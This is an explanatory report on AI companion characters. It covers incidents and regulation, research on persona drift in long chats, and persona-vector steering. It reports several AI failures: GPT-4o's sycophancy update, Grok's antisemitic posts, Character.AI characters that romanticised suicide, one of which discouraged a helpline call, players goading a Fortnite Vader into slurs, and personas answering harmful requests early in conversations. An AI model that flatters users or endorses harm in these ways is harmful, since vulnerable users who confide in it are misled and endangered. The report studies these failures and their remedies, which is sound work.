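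MiniMax had a similar problem with Glow, an early companion app. It withdrew Glow from several app stores in April 2023 because of pornographic content, according to Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026). Glow's product manager said that 80% of users had suggestive or explicit conversations with the companions they made. At that rate, filtering such conversations changes the product for most users.

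### GPT-4o, April 2025 to February 2026

ChatGPT is a default assistant rather than an invented character, but many people treated it as a companion. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. The update made the model flatter users and endorse poor ideas. A week later, the company explained what had happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

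The update had changed the model's weights. Among other things, OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It concluded that the changes together had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check. The update did well in automated tests and in a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and released the update anyway. People like being agreed with, so training on their ratings is a more serious version of XiaoIce's problem with its engagement target.

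To correct this, OpenAI first edited the system prompt, which quickly reduced the worst of the behaviour. It then restored the previous version of the model, which took about a day and was possible because the company still had the old weights. The rollback came after only a few days, before many users could have become attached to the flattering version.

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT, but so many users protested that it restored the model for paying subscribers within days. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. By then, families had sued OpenAI, alleging that conversations with GPT-4o had contributed to suicides and delusions. Some users missed the model's warmth, which may have been hard to separate from the agreeableness that others considered dangerous.

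A user who moves to a newer model keeps the saved memories and can write instructions asking it to behave like the old one. The experiments with prompted and trained characters suggest that text can recover part of a personality. But the user has no access to the old weights and can't check how close the copy is.

### Grok, July 2025

xAI's chatbot Grok answers people on the social network X when they mention its account. On 8 July 2025 it posted antisemitic messages and called itself "MechaHitler". Two days earlier, xAI had added a line to Grok's published system prompt telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. It now deleted that line.

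In its apology on 12 July, however, xAI mainly blamed a different piece of text. A software update had brought back some old instructions for 16 hours. xAI removed instructions one at a time to see which caused the trouble, and named three: to tell it like it is and not be afraid of offending people, to reflect the tone and context of the post Grok was answering, and to reply like a human and be engaging. In a thread full of hate speech, these instructions led Grok to write more of the same. xAI said the underlying model had not changed.

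This explanation is much more useful than Microsoft's after Tay, which did not make clear what had changed inside the system. The three lines look harmless, and an author could easily put similar ones in Bram's definition. "Match the user's tone" works well with Jonas but badly with someone who wants Bram to insult ferry passengers by nationality. An operator should therefore test even a one-sentence prompt edit on hostile conversations as well as pleasant ones.

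### Darth Vader in *Fortnite*, May 2025

On 16 May 2025, Epic Games added a talking Darth Vader to its online game *Fortnite*. Players could recruit him and speak to him aloud. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote his lines, and a model from ElevenLabs spoke them in the voice of the late James Earl Jones, with his family's permission. Players soon got Vader to swear and repeat a slur. Epic said it had released a fix within 30 minutes.

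Epic didn't say whether the fix changed the prompt, a filter or both. Either change can work that fast. Fixing a game character is also easier in some ways than fixing a companion, because players already know how Vader should talk, and few of them have a private history with him that a fix could spoil. The performers' union SAG-AFTRA filed an unfair labour practice charge over a separate issue, arguing that an Epic subsidiary had replaced actors' work without bargaining with the union.

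### Character.AI: memory, models and dull conversations

On Character.AI, users write the characters and can publish them for others. A character's author can change it for everyone who chats with it by editing its definition. The company controls the model, the filters and the rules. The person chatting controls only a few memory features, which let them pin messages, describe themselves in a profile, and write up to 400 characters of text as fixed notes for a chat. These features add text to the context window, which helps a character remember, for example, that the user has a sister, but they can't bring back an old model or switch off a filter.

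Users have long complained that characters have become forgetful or dull. RoboRhythms' *Character AI looking for a buyer or new funding*, a blog post for such users, raises the possibility of "safer but blander conversations" under a new owner. These sources are weak evidence that the characters changed, and there are several possible causes if they did. Filters can remove a villain's menace along with the content they are meant to block. The underlying model also changed. Google hired Character.AI's founders in August 2024 and licensed its technology, and the company then moved from its own model to open ones made by Meta, DeepSeek and others, according to Sacra's *Character.AI Loses Proprietary Model Control*. A character written for the old model would have kept its name and definition while running on a different one. Characters also drift over long chats. Separating these causes would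 require running the same conversations on the old and new models, with and without the filter, which users cannot do.

The company also deletes characters. In 2025 it removed Elsa, Darth Vader and other Disney characters after Disney sent a legal demand, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026).

### Shutting out minors

Character.AI had strong reasons to intervene. In 2024, Megan Garcia sued the company after her 14-year-old son, who had become deeply attached to one of its characters, died by suicide. *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt* (Dupré, 2026) describes characters devoted to suicide that were available on the service soon after that lawsuit. They were described as offering support and prevention, but in conversation they romanticised suicide, and one discouraged a tester from contacting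 a helpline. A company therefore cannot check millions of characters just by reading their descriptions.

On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots*). It first limited them to two hours a day, then began cutting off access in late November. Sherwood News reported that some heavy users got a few more weeks of hour-long chats with the characters they already knew, to "help minimize disruption". The company offered teenagers a replacement called Stories, which Engadget's *Character.ai launches guided Stories format after banning teens from its chatbots* compares to choose-your-own-adventure apps. The user picks two or three characters and a genre, then makes choices as the plot unfolds.

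An age limit excludes minors but leaves the characters unchanged for adults, so it affects adults less than a filter does. Its weakness is the age check. Ryan's *Character.AI Could Sell Millions of Private Chats* reports that the New York attorney general's office tested accounts registered to children aged 12 to 15 and counted 669 harmful interactions in 50 hours. Character.AI disputed the office's description of its safety practices and pointed to its age verification, its filters and its limits on chat for minors.

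### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating while it reorganises or finds a buyer. Character Technologies was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, according to CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", as quoted in CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. The company would have closed the platform if nobody had offered to run it.

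The company reprinted the court's notice of the sale in *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). The sale covers "all or substantially all" of the assets, which the buyer would receive as free of earlier claims as the law allows. The auction was set for 1 December.

*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), a company statement of 2 December, gives the auction results. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a new company, won the platform, including the brand, apps and AI models, with a bid worth over $32 million, of which $24.7 million is cash. Disney won a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of the technology for $20 million. Neither sale is final. The court will hear the matter on 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to complete the sales around the end of the month. Immersive Holdings is the backup bidder for the platform.

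If the court approves, adults' accounts, characters and chat histories will move to the new owner so that people can carry on, but the accounts and associated data of users under 18 will not. This could also affect adults, because a teenager may have written a popular character they use, and the statement doesn't cover what would happen to it. The statement also contains no promise that the characters will behave as before. Smirks and Pangs would own the models and could immediately replace them, rewrite the prompts or tighten the filters.

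A coalition of attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia opposes selling the data on these terms. Their objection concerns more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered with an age under 18, according to Infobae's *Character.AI será vendida en una subasta por quiebra* (2026). Some of the chats are about self-harm, eating disorders or suicidal thoughts. The coalition argues that the purchase contract would not require the buyer to follow the current privacy policy or honour deletion requests. It wants the court to at least exclude the most sensitive data and set conditions for the rest. The company has since excluded minors' accounts, but the accounts of teenagers who registered as adults may still be transferred if the age checks missed them.

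California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, accuses Character.AI of breaking a promise not to sell users' data, according to Qazinform's *Character.AI data sale faces growing opposition from U.S. states*. The company replies that it is selling a working service to a new operator, not data to a data broker. CBS News reports that the company's privacy policy also allows it to disclose chats in connection with a sale. Both descriptions of the sale are accurate, because a new operator needs the chats to keep users' relationships with their characters going. A user like Jonas might least want a stranger to own the very chats that let Bram remember him.

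Users can export their data, but Tom's Guide's *Character.AI files for bankruptcy* warns that a copy may not behave like the original character, because the export doesn't include the company's model and harness.

### What the law requires

Rules for companion characters are in force in California, New York and China. California and New York have also adopted stricter rules for minors, which take effect in 2027.

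| | California | New York | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force in December 2026 | A protocol for suicidal users; for known minors, a notice that they are talking to AI and a break reminder every three hours | A protocol for suicidal users; a notice at the start and every three hours that the companion is not human | Reminders after two hours of continuous use; intervention in a crisis; no virtual partners or relatives for minors |
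| Starting in 2027 | For children, memory and notifications off by default, at most one hour at a time and two hours a day | For minors, no claims of feelings or a personal relationship, and no use of personal details from earlier sessions | |

California's new law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of its requirements start on 1 July, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*. Only a parent can change the default settings, although the memory rule has some exceptions for users aged 16 and over. Companies must also take reasonable steps to stop a companion chatbot from discouraging breaks, claiming to be conscious, expressing romantic interest in a child, or asking for purchases to keep the relationship going. Families can sue over serious harm, and intentional violations carry penalties of up to $15,000 per affected child.

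An operator must check every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. Under the second option, Bram would forget Jonas even if Jonas were an adult, unless the company actually knew that he was. An earlier version of the bill, analysed by the California State Assembly, counted the use of "information or analysis" from conversations as memory. A rule worded that way would cover reflections such as "Jonas always thinks he has failed", as well as the messages they came from.

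California's definition of a companion chatbot excludes certain video-game characters. A Darth Vader who talks only about the game would probably be exempt, but one who will also discuss a player's troubles at school might not be. The state has also banned the sale of toys containing companion chatbots until 2031, according to Mondaq's *California Enacts Five Children's Online Privacy Laws*.

New York's governor signed its stricter law on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January. It lists twelve kinds of "unsafe" features. According to the Indian Express article *How New York’s proposed law restricts AI chatbot interaction with children*, a companion may not present its output to a minor as a personal opinion, flatter the minor, ask unprompted questions about feelings, or use what it learned in an earlier session about the minor's health or personal life. Bram would lose most of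 his personality under these rules. He could discuss tides with a 15-year-old, but not say that he misses the tips or ask how the exam went.

The penalties can include closing the chatbot and destroying data (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). *New York passes law restricting minors' use of AI chatbots* (AFP, 2026) reports that the industry group Tech:NYC criticises the law's "vague language" and fears that it will cut young people off from useful tools. The vagueness is a problem, because the law doesn't define flattery and a company could easily respond by making its characters bland. But a law that banned only claims to be human would miss much of what makes young people attached to companions.

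China's rules came into force on 15 July 2026. They cover services that imitate a person's character and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction, but not customer service, work or education tools. Children under 14 need a guardian's consent, and providers must offer minors a special mode with time limits, alerts to guardians and a way to block particular characters, according to Hunton's *China’s First Regulatory Framework for Virtual Companions Soon to Take Effect*. Providers may share users' conversations with third parties only with explicit consent or when the law requires it. They must also submit a safety assessment when they launch a service and again when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users.

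The rules allow companions for adults, but some large companies closed theirs anyway. Tencent removed the companions from its chatbot Yuanbao on 30 June. ByteDance and Alibaba closed those on Doubao and Qwen on the day the rules took effect, ten days after announcing the closures, according to Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line*. Alibaba shut its service at once. ByteDance gave users three months to move their data to its companion app Maoxiang before deleting it on 15 October, Sixth Tone reports. Closing a side feature of a general chatbot is cheaper than making it comply, so strict rules can lead companies to remove characters that the rules allow.

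### Continuity against correction

Users who want continuity can reasonably complain that a company sells them a companion that will be there tomorrow, encourages them to confide in it, and then alters or removes it. None of the legal requirements above obliges a company to keep a character as it was. Bankruptcy law may not protect users much either. *What is left of an AI companion when its company goes bankrupt?* (EshAlora, 2026) reports that Character Technologies told the court it did not believe its roughly 163 million present and past users were creditors.

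Jaime Banks surveyed users of Soulmate, a companion app that closed in September 2023, for her study *Deletion, departure, death* (2024). Some experienced the closure as a death and others were hardly affected. Some tried to recreate their companion on another service. These differences are a reason for companies to give users notice and a working export, which cost companies little and help the users who need them.

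Operators have to correct harm, however, sometimes before they can ask anyone. Nobody has a good claim to keeping a character that talks a teenager out of calling a helpline. Nor can a company always separate out the harmful part. If flattery is in the weights, restoring the old model for users who liked it also restores the flattery. Replika kept an old version for existing adult users, which is sensible when the dispute is about taste or decency but much less suitable when the old version is dangerous.

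Correcting a fault quickly helps both the company and its users. OpenAI withdrew the flattering update within days, and few people missed it. But GPT-4o had been available for well over a year when OpenAI first tried to remove it, and teenagers had been chatting on Character.AI for up to three years. A fault that lasts that long becomes part of the character people know, so testing before release protects continuity as well as safety.

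EshAlora argues that paying a company for access to a companion can't guarantee that it stays the same, because that always depends on the company, its money and its next buyer. In her view, real continuity requires keeping the weights and the memories on one's own drive. This would protect Bram from bankruptcies and updates, but nobody but Jonas could step in if Bram started giving him dangerous advice.

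## Measuring drift in long conversations, 2024 to 2026

Until 2024, the evidence that characters change within a single conversation was mostly anecdotes from users who noticed that a chatbot had stopped following its instructions after a while. Researchers have since found ways to measure the change, so they can compare models and test remedies.

### Asking the same questions again

One method is to interview the character repeatedly and see how its answers change. Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, use three questions: what values guide the character's decisions, how it copes with stress, and what motivates it at this stage of its life. The measurement works like this:

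1. Before the conversation starts, the model reads the character definition and answers the questions.
2. Before each later turn, the software copies the conversation so far, puts the same questions to the copy, and then discards the copy.
3. A separate model converts every answer into an embedding, also called a vector.
4. The software calculates how far each answer has moved from the first answer to the same question, and averages the results.

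Using a copy is important because if Bram had to explain his values in the live conversation, his answer would stay in the context window and reinforce his personality in later replies.

With K questions, the drift at turn t is:

drift = (1/K) Σₖ [1 − cos(aₖ⁰, aₖᵗ)]

Here aₖ⁰ is the vector of the first answer to question k, and aₖᵗ is the vector at turn t. The cosine is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. (Luo and Laban report the three questions separately, but the average is convenient.) Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers or more, but two are enough for an invented example:

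| Question to Bram | First answer | Answer at turn 20 | Cosine | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What guides your decisions? | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| How do you cope with stress? | (1, 0) | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| What motivates you? | (0, 1) | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.60 | 0.40 |

These vectors all have length 1, so the cosine is the sum of the products, for example 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96. The average distance is 0.21.

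In this example, Bram's three later answers have the same vector, as they might if he had started answering everything with the same polite generalities. The average does not show this because it measures only how far the answers have moved, not where. It also treats the first answers as correct, so if Bram had wrongly claimed to be a baker from the start, he would show no drift. Embeddings can place "I miss the sea" close to "I don't miss the sea", so a complete reversal may look like a small change. The measure also does not distinguish growth from drift or show whether Bram behaves as he describes himself.

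### Eight rounds of self-chat

In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) introduced the idea of testing a model in the middle of a conversation. They had two copies of LLaMA-2-70B, an open model from Meta, talk to each other for eight rounds. Each copy had its own system prompt, drawn from a set of 100. Some prompts described a character, while others specified a language, an answer format or a fact to remember.

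For each round, the researchers replaced the other speaker's message with a test question, and a short program scored the answer from 0 to 1. If the prompt was to always reply in French, the score was the estimated probability that the answer was in French. This method needs neither vectors nor a judging model, but it works much better for measuring whether an answer is in French than it would for measuring whether it is gruff.

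Across 200 conversations, the model followed its prompt less and less over the eight rounds, and the decline was significant. It also gradually adopted the other speaker's instructions, which it could pick up only from that speaker's messages. GPT-3.5 Turbo kept to its prompt better, but its score still fell by 10%.

Li and colleagues suspected that the model was giving less attention to the system prompt. When a language model produces a token, it gives a weight to every earlier token, and these attention weights add up to 1. The researchers tracked π, the share that goes to the system prompt. In the smaller LLaMA-2-7B, π stayed almost level while the model wrote a reply and dropped sharply between turns, whereas evenly spread attention would have made it fall smoothly as the text grew. They explain this with a simplified mathematical model in which the language model's own words stay close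 to the prompt in its internal space, while a user's words can point in new directions.

The paper's measurements show that the model's attention to the prompt and its obedience decline together, but the paper acknowledges that they don't show that one causes the other. The main example also comes from a single attention head, one of many parts of the model that distribute attention.

The proposed correction, split-softmax, raises the prompt's share of attention from π to πᵏ, with k between 0 and 1, and scales down the rest. With k = 0.5, the prompt's share rises from 0.04 to 0.20, and the share for the rest of the text falls from 0.96 to 0.80. Li and colleagues compared split-softmax with repeating the system prompt before the user's messages and with classifier-free guidance, which runs the model with and without the prompt and exaggerates the difference.

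All three methods made the model more obedient but lowered its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, so the researchers compared them at settings that lowered the score by about the same amount. Guidance worked very well in the first round but not in longer conversations. Split-softmax worked better than repetition early on, and repetition worked better later, although it used much of the context window. Repetition therefore looks the most useful for a companion, whose conversations can be long. It is also the easiest to apply, because split-softmax requires access to the model's internals, which customers of commercial models don't have.

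### Larger models and invented pasts

*Examining Identity Drift in Conversations of LLM Agents* (Choi, Hong and colleagues, 2024) compared nine models. Two copies of each model discussed 36 personal questions about topics such as friendship, regrets and embarrassing memories, which psychologists had used to make strangers feel close. After 12, 24 and 36 questions, the models filled in 14 psychological questionnaires with 40 scales in all. The table shows how many scales did not change significantly when the models had no assigned character.

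| Model family | Smallest | Larger | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 23 (8B) | 6 (70B) | 7 (405B) |
| Mixtral | 27 (8x7B) | 19 (8x22B) | |
| Qwen 2 | 20 (7B) | 16 (72B) | |

The sizes of the two GPT models are not public. GPT-3.5 Turbo was stable on 7 scales and GPT-4o on 5.

Choi and colleagues suggest that larger models drift more because they invent details about themselves. If a model makes up a painful childhood memory in answer to one question, that memory is in its context window for the next, and the model treats it as a fact about itself. The smaller models were stable partly because they often replied that they were AIs and explained the topic in general terms instead of inventing personal details, so they would be a poor choice for Bram. The counts also don't show how large the changes were, only whether a statistical test detected them.

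The researchers then gave short character descriptions to GPT-4o and Llama 405B, two of the least stable models. GPT-4o was stable on 6 scales with emotionally sensitive characters and on 2 with outgoing, goal-oriented ones, so on average it did no better than without a character. Llama improved from 7 scales without a character to 10 with the sensitive characters and 16 with the outgoing ones. Short descriptions evidently don't keep every model stable. A longer biography might help by leaving the model fewer details to invent, such as whether the character had brothers, but Choi and colleagues did not test this.

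### A hundred rounds with Gaston and HAL 9000

In both studies, models talked to each other, which makes it hard to separate the effect of a long conversation from the influence of the other model. *Persistent Personas?*, published in March 2026, avoided this by giving every model the same list of user messages.

The researchers tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and two sizes each of Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Llama-Nemotron. The models played eight fictional characters, including Gaston, HAL 9000 and the vampire Lestat. Each conversation lasted more than 100 rounds, longer than 99.99% of those in WildChat, a large collection of real chats. In half of the conversations, the user interviewed the character, asking for example about its favourite book. In the other half, the user wanted practical help, such as a plan for four days in Lyon or a recipe for shortbread. Every model also had the same conversations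 without playing a character.

Holding a new 100-round conversation for every test question would have taken a lot of computation, so the researchers cut each finished conversation at ten points, from the empty start to the full length, and added the test questions at each point. A judging model graded most of the replies. Its agreement with one of the researchers was substantial (a Cohen's kappa of 0.65, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

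The characters became less consistent, knew less about their own background and kept less of their style of speaking. All three declined more in the practical conversations, even when the researchers controlled for the amount of text. On a Big Five questionnaire, the characters' scores moved away from their intended traits and towards the scores of the same model without a character.

A count of typical words confirmed that the characters were mostly turning back into ordinary assistants rather than becoming confused. At the start, for instance, Gaston's answers contained "magnificent" and talk of fights, while the plain model's contained phrases like "as an AI". Over the conversation, the character's patterns became rarer and the plain model's more common. By the end, 41% fewer patterns distinguished the two.

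As the characters faded, they followed general instructions better, and in the interviews they nearly caught up with the plain models. In the practical conversations, their answers improved at first, but later both the characters and the plain models gave worse answers, so long conversations cause problems besides the loss of character. On a stricter test, with rules such as using at least four different conjunctions, the characters were less accurate for most of the conversation, and their results in the practical conversations declined steadily.

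The safety results followed a similar pattern. At the start, characters were more likely than the plain models to answer harmful questions and also more likely to refuse harmless ones. When someone asked how to kill a person as painfully as possible, Lestat began to answer at the start of the conversation but refused after 102 rounds. But after long interviews, the characters also refused more harmless requests. Mary Sibley, a witch from a television series, at first helped to stage a massacre for a TV show but refused after 102 rounds. An operator who tests a character's safety only at the end of a long chat could therefore miss the start, when the character is most likely to give a harmful answer.

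In *Persistent Personas?*, larger models lost less of their characters. The study measured something different from Choi and colleagues, whose results it seems to contradict. Choi and colleagues mostly tested whether a model without a character kept giving the same answers about itself, which a small model can do by repeating that it is an AI. Playing Gaston for 100 rounds is harder, and larger models are better at it. The *Persistent Personas?* result is more relevant to companions.

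### When the assistant itself drifts

Even the default assistant, towards which these characters drifted, can change in a long session. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *CONTEXTECHO* using 57 long work sessions, most of them programming, donated by users of the coding tools Claude Code and Codex CLI.

At chosen points in a session, the researchers copied it, asked the copy an unrelated question such as "What's your favorite programming language and why?", and then discarded the copy. A judging model scored the answers from 0 to 3. "I don't have personal preferences" is typical of the default assistant and scored 3, while committing to Python without hedging scored 0. The researchers also asked the same questions after meaningless filler text of the same length, and defined drift as the score after the filler minus the score after the real session.

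On one session with 1,242 user messages, 17 of 23 models drifted by at least 0.30 points. Drift varied widely among models from the same company, from −0.05 points for Claude Opus 4.1 to 0.83 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Among the newest models, tested in September 2026, Claude Opus 5 drifted by 1.20 points, Claude Fable 5.1 by 0.16 and GPT-6 by 0.01.

The measured drift depends partly on the judge. The main judge found that Claude Sonnet 5 drifted by 0.17 points on average over all 57 sessions, but the averages from five judges ranged from −0.12 to 0.17, so it is uncertain whether this model drifted much. The comparison between models is more reliable, since every judge placed Claude Haiku and GPT-5.5 above Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

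The drift usually started early and then stopped growing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had drifted by 0.68 points after one step of the session, while Sonnet 4.6 had drifted by 0.04 after 5 steps and 0.68 after 25. A shuffled session or somebody else's session had much the same effect as the real one, so the cause seems to be working text in general rather than any particular event in the session.

A preference for Python is harmless, but the change also affected other replies. When users asked for a single command with no introduction, Sonnet 4.6 typically wrote about seven times as much after a real session as after filler. The models still answered plain questions about identity, such as "Are you a person?", almost exactly as they should.

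### Two models in one conversation

More characters now talk to other AI systems in games and simulations, and those systems can change them too. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. They first paired each model with a copy of itself and converted the last replies into vectors. Each model's vectors ended up in their own region, even when the model had no instructions to support or oppose anything.

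They then paired different models and calculated a pull for each one. A pull of 0 means the model ended where it does when talking to itself, and a pull of 1 means it ended where its partner does when talking to itself. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest average pull, 0.27, and GPT-4.1 nano had the highest, 0.67. On average, the final replies of two different models were 23.6% closer together than when each model had talked to itself, but the results ranged from 68% closer for one pair to slightly farther apart for another.

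The measured pull is probably somewhat too high, because a model whose endings vary a lot between runs would get a positive value even if its partner had no influence. The models also moved further sideways than towards their partners. A judging model that scored particular habits gave clearer evidence. Claude Haiku often commented on the conversation itself, and its partners began to do this more than they did when talking to copies of themselves. Other models, including GPT-4o mini, made their partners more flattering.

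Luo and Laban studied a more extreme form of imitation, in which one speaker takes over the other's role. In one of their simulations, a client overwhelmed by her finances asks an adviser for help. Two messages later she asks the adviser, "Have you thought about creating a budget first?", and by the end she is offering emotional support.

Luo and Laban traced much of this role swapping to how the software labels messages. Chat models learn to expect messages labelled "user" and "assistant", but when two models talk to each other, the same label means "me" for one and "you" for the other. Their method stores who wrote each message and relabels the history for each model, so that its own lines appear under "self" and the other's under "partner". With a standard shared transcript, human raters found swapped roles in 9% to 82% of conversations, depending on the pair of models. With the relabelled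 history, they found none. A judging model still flagged 3% to 24% of the relabelled conversations, but the human raters disagreed.

Relabelling reduced drift much less than it reduced swapped roles. With GPT-4o mini, the distance from the first answers fell by 0.02 to 0.04, depending on the question, on a scale from 0 to 2. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the answers about motivation did not reliably improve. A designer whose characters talk to each other should still relabel the history, but relabelling alone does not stop drift.

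### Attention, habit or imitation

These studies offer three explanations for drift: the model pays less attention to the character's definition, it returns to its default personality, or it imitates what it reads. The explanations are partly compatible, because fading attention explains why the definition loses its influence and the other two explain what replaces it.

The best evidence for fading attention is that Li and colleagues reduced drift by increasing attention to the prompt, but this could work even if fading attention did not cause the drift. Length alone also cannot explain why practical conversations weakened the characters more than interviews with a similar amount of text. Ding and colleagues found that real sessions caused more drift than filler of the same length, but their calculation subtracts the filler's effect, so it cannot show how much length contributes.

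For a character talking to a person, the return to the default assistant has the strongest support. In *Persistent Personas?* the traits, the wording, the instruction following and the safety behaviour mostly moved towards those of the plain model, and there was no second model to imitate. A request for a shortbread recipe also resembles the situations in which the assistant learned its manner, which could be why practical conversations were harder on the characters. (Other researchers have looked for this default personality in the model's activations, along a direction they call the Assistant Axis.)

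Imitation matters more when the other speaker is a model with strong habits. It is also the most likely explanation for Ding and colleagues' results, since the models were reading transcripts full of another assistant's confident remarks. A model can also imitate its own earlier messages, including invented details like those Choi and colleagues observed. Bram will probably drift mainly towards a polite assistant when he talks with Jonas, but he may drift towards another talkative character if he talks with one.

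A better test would keep the conversation's length fixed, vary the subject and the other speaker's style separately, and measure whether the character becomes more like the plain model or more like the other speaker. None of these studies did all of this.

### Repeating, summarising or restarting

Ding and colleagues tested several kinds of reminder on Claude Sonnet 5 in ten of the sessions. The scores use the same 0-to-3 scale, where 3 is the default assistant's usual manner.

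| What the researchers added | Score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.54 |
| An unrelated exchange of the same shape | 1.90 to 2.16 |
| A short reminder with an example | 2.91 |
| The instruction at the start and again just before the question | 2.99 |

The unrelated exchanges helped a little, so part of the benefit comes from any orderly interruption and the rest from the reminder's content. These scores somewhat overstate the benefit, because the reminder was that the model had no aesthetic preferences, and the test questions were about its preferences. This kind of reminder might help less with a quality like gruffness, which one sentence cannot fully describe.

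On four Claude models, the reminder also worked better in the recent conversation than in the system prompt. With Sonnet 4.5, for example, it scored 3.00 in the conversation and 2.57 in the system prompt. A single reminder still worked about 100 messages later, but restating the user's original goal for the session soon lost its effect. For Bram, the harness could insert two or three lines of his definition, including a sample of his speech, shortly before Jonas's latest message. This would use far fewer tokens than repeating the whole definition.

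Summarising works less well. When a coding session becomes too long, the tool replaces the older messages with a summary, a process called compaction. This happened 169 times in the 57 sessions, and drift changed by only −0.03 points on average. These summaries are written to keep the work going, so they wouldn't necessarily restore a character's manner. The identity summaries that Lin and colleagues refreshed every ten turns did reduce drift in most of their tests, but they described the character and also came with a shorter history. The content of a summary therefore probably matters more than the act of summarising.

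Restarting removes the text that caused the drift, and the characters in *Persistent Personas?* were most faithful in an empty conversation. But a companion restarted without a memory store forgets the user. The harness can carry over facts about Jonas, but carrying over long stretches of old dialogue is risky, since a few steps of a real session were enough to make some models drift again. The harness also has to load the character's definition every time, which does not always happen when an agent resumes a session.

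No study has compared all three remedies on the same invented character. It would be sensible to start a fresh conversation with Bram each day, using his full definition and the relevant memories, and to add a short reminder when a conversation runs long. Training the model for consistency, as Abdulhai and colleagues did, could reduce the need for reminders, but only developers who can change the model's weights can do this.

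A remedy that keeps a character from fading may also preserve its safety weaknesses. The characters in *Persistent Personas?* became more likely to refuse harmful requests as they faded, so an operator who prevents the fading may not get that improvement. Tests for harmful answers should include conversations in which the reminder has just appeared, when Bram is most like himself.

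## Reading and steering traits inside the model, 2025 to 2026

The drift tests described so far judge a character by what it writes, which can be misleading. In one experiment in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, ten agents kept chatting normally after losing their character definition, but when asked who was speaking, all ten said they were Claude.

Researchers who can run a model themselves can also look at its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Since 2025 they have found that many traits each correspond to a direction in these numbers. This lets them strengthen or weaken a trait, and measure it without waiting for it to appear in the text.

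### From opposed prompts to a direction

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes an automated way to find such a direction from a trait's name and a short description. The researchers tried it on two small open models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They concentrated on evil, flattery and making things up, with some experiments on politeness, apathy, humour and optimism. For gruffness, the method would work like this:

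1. A language model writes opposed prompts, some asking for gruff answers and some for warm ones.
2. The model under study answers the same questions under both kinds of prompt.
3. The software records the activations during the replies and averages them, once for the gruff replies and once for the warm ones.
4. It subtracts the warm average from the gruff average. The difference is the persona vector.

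Both sets of replies answer the same questions, so most of what concerns the subject cancels out in the subtraction.

A model computes in dozens of successive stages, called layers, and its activations at each layer consist of thousands of numbers. This invented example uses only two. If the activations average (5, 6) for the gruff replies and (2, 2) for the warm ones, the difference is (3, 4). Dividing this by its length, 5, gives the direction v = (0.6, 0.8).

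### Measuring a trait and changing it

To measure the trait in a new reply, the software averages the reply's activations and calculates how far they reach along the direction, which mathematicians call a projection. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) scores traits in this way. With v = (0.6, 0.8), the score is 0.6 times the first number plus 0.8 times the second:

| | Activations | Score |
|---|---|---|
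| Average gruff reply | (5, 6) | 7.8 |
| Average warm reply | (2, 2) | 2.8 |
| Bram's latest reply | (4, 3) | 4.8 |

Bram's latest reply is 40% of the way from warm to gruff. If he normally scores about 7, he has lost much of his gruffness. The model computes the activations anyway, so this check takes much less computation than having a second model judge every reply. It can also give an early warning, since Anthropic found that the vector for evil became active before the model began writing an evil reply.

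Steering uses the same direction. While the model writes, the software adds a multiple of v to the activations:

h′ = h + λv

Here h stands for the activations at one layer and λ for the steering strength. With λ = 3, Bram's (4, 3) becomes (5.8, 5.4), which scores 7.8, the gruff average. A negative λ would make him warmer. In Anthropic's tests, adding the three main vectors made the models talk about unethical acts, flatter the user or invent facts. These results are better evidence than a correlation because they show that changing the activations changes the behaviour.

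The vector can also come from a fine-tuned model instead of prompts. Mukherjee and colleagues took a vector for unsafe behaviour from a model they had fine-tuned to be unsafe, and added it to a separate model. A designer could perhaps get a vector for Bram's manner from a fine-tuned copy in the same way, but the researchers tried this only with the unsafe character.

*VSPO* (2026) cites research showing that the results of steering depend heavily on the layer, the strength and how the vector was made, and that one vector can change several traits at once. Gruff replies tend to be short, for instance, so a vector for gruffness may also make Bram say less. Steering was also less reliable than training in the tests of Open Character Training. *VSPO* combines the two by steering the model during reinforcement learning, so that the behaviour becomes part of the weights.

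### Personality changes caused by fine-tuning

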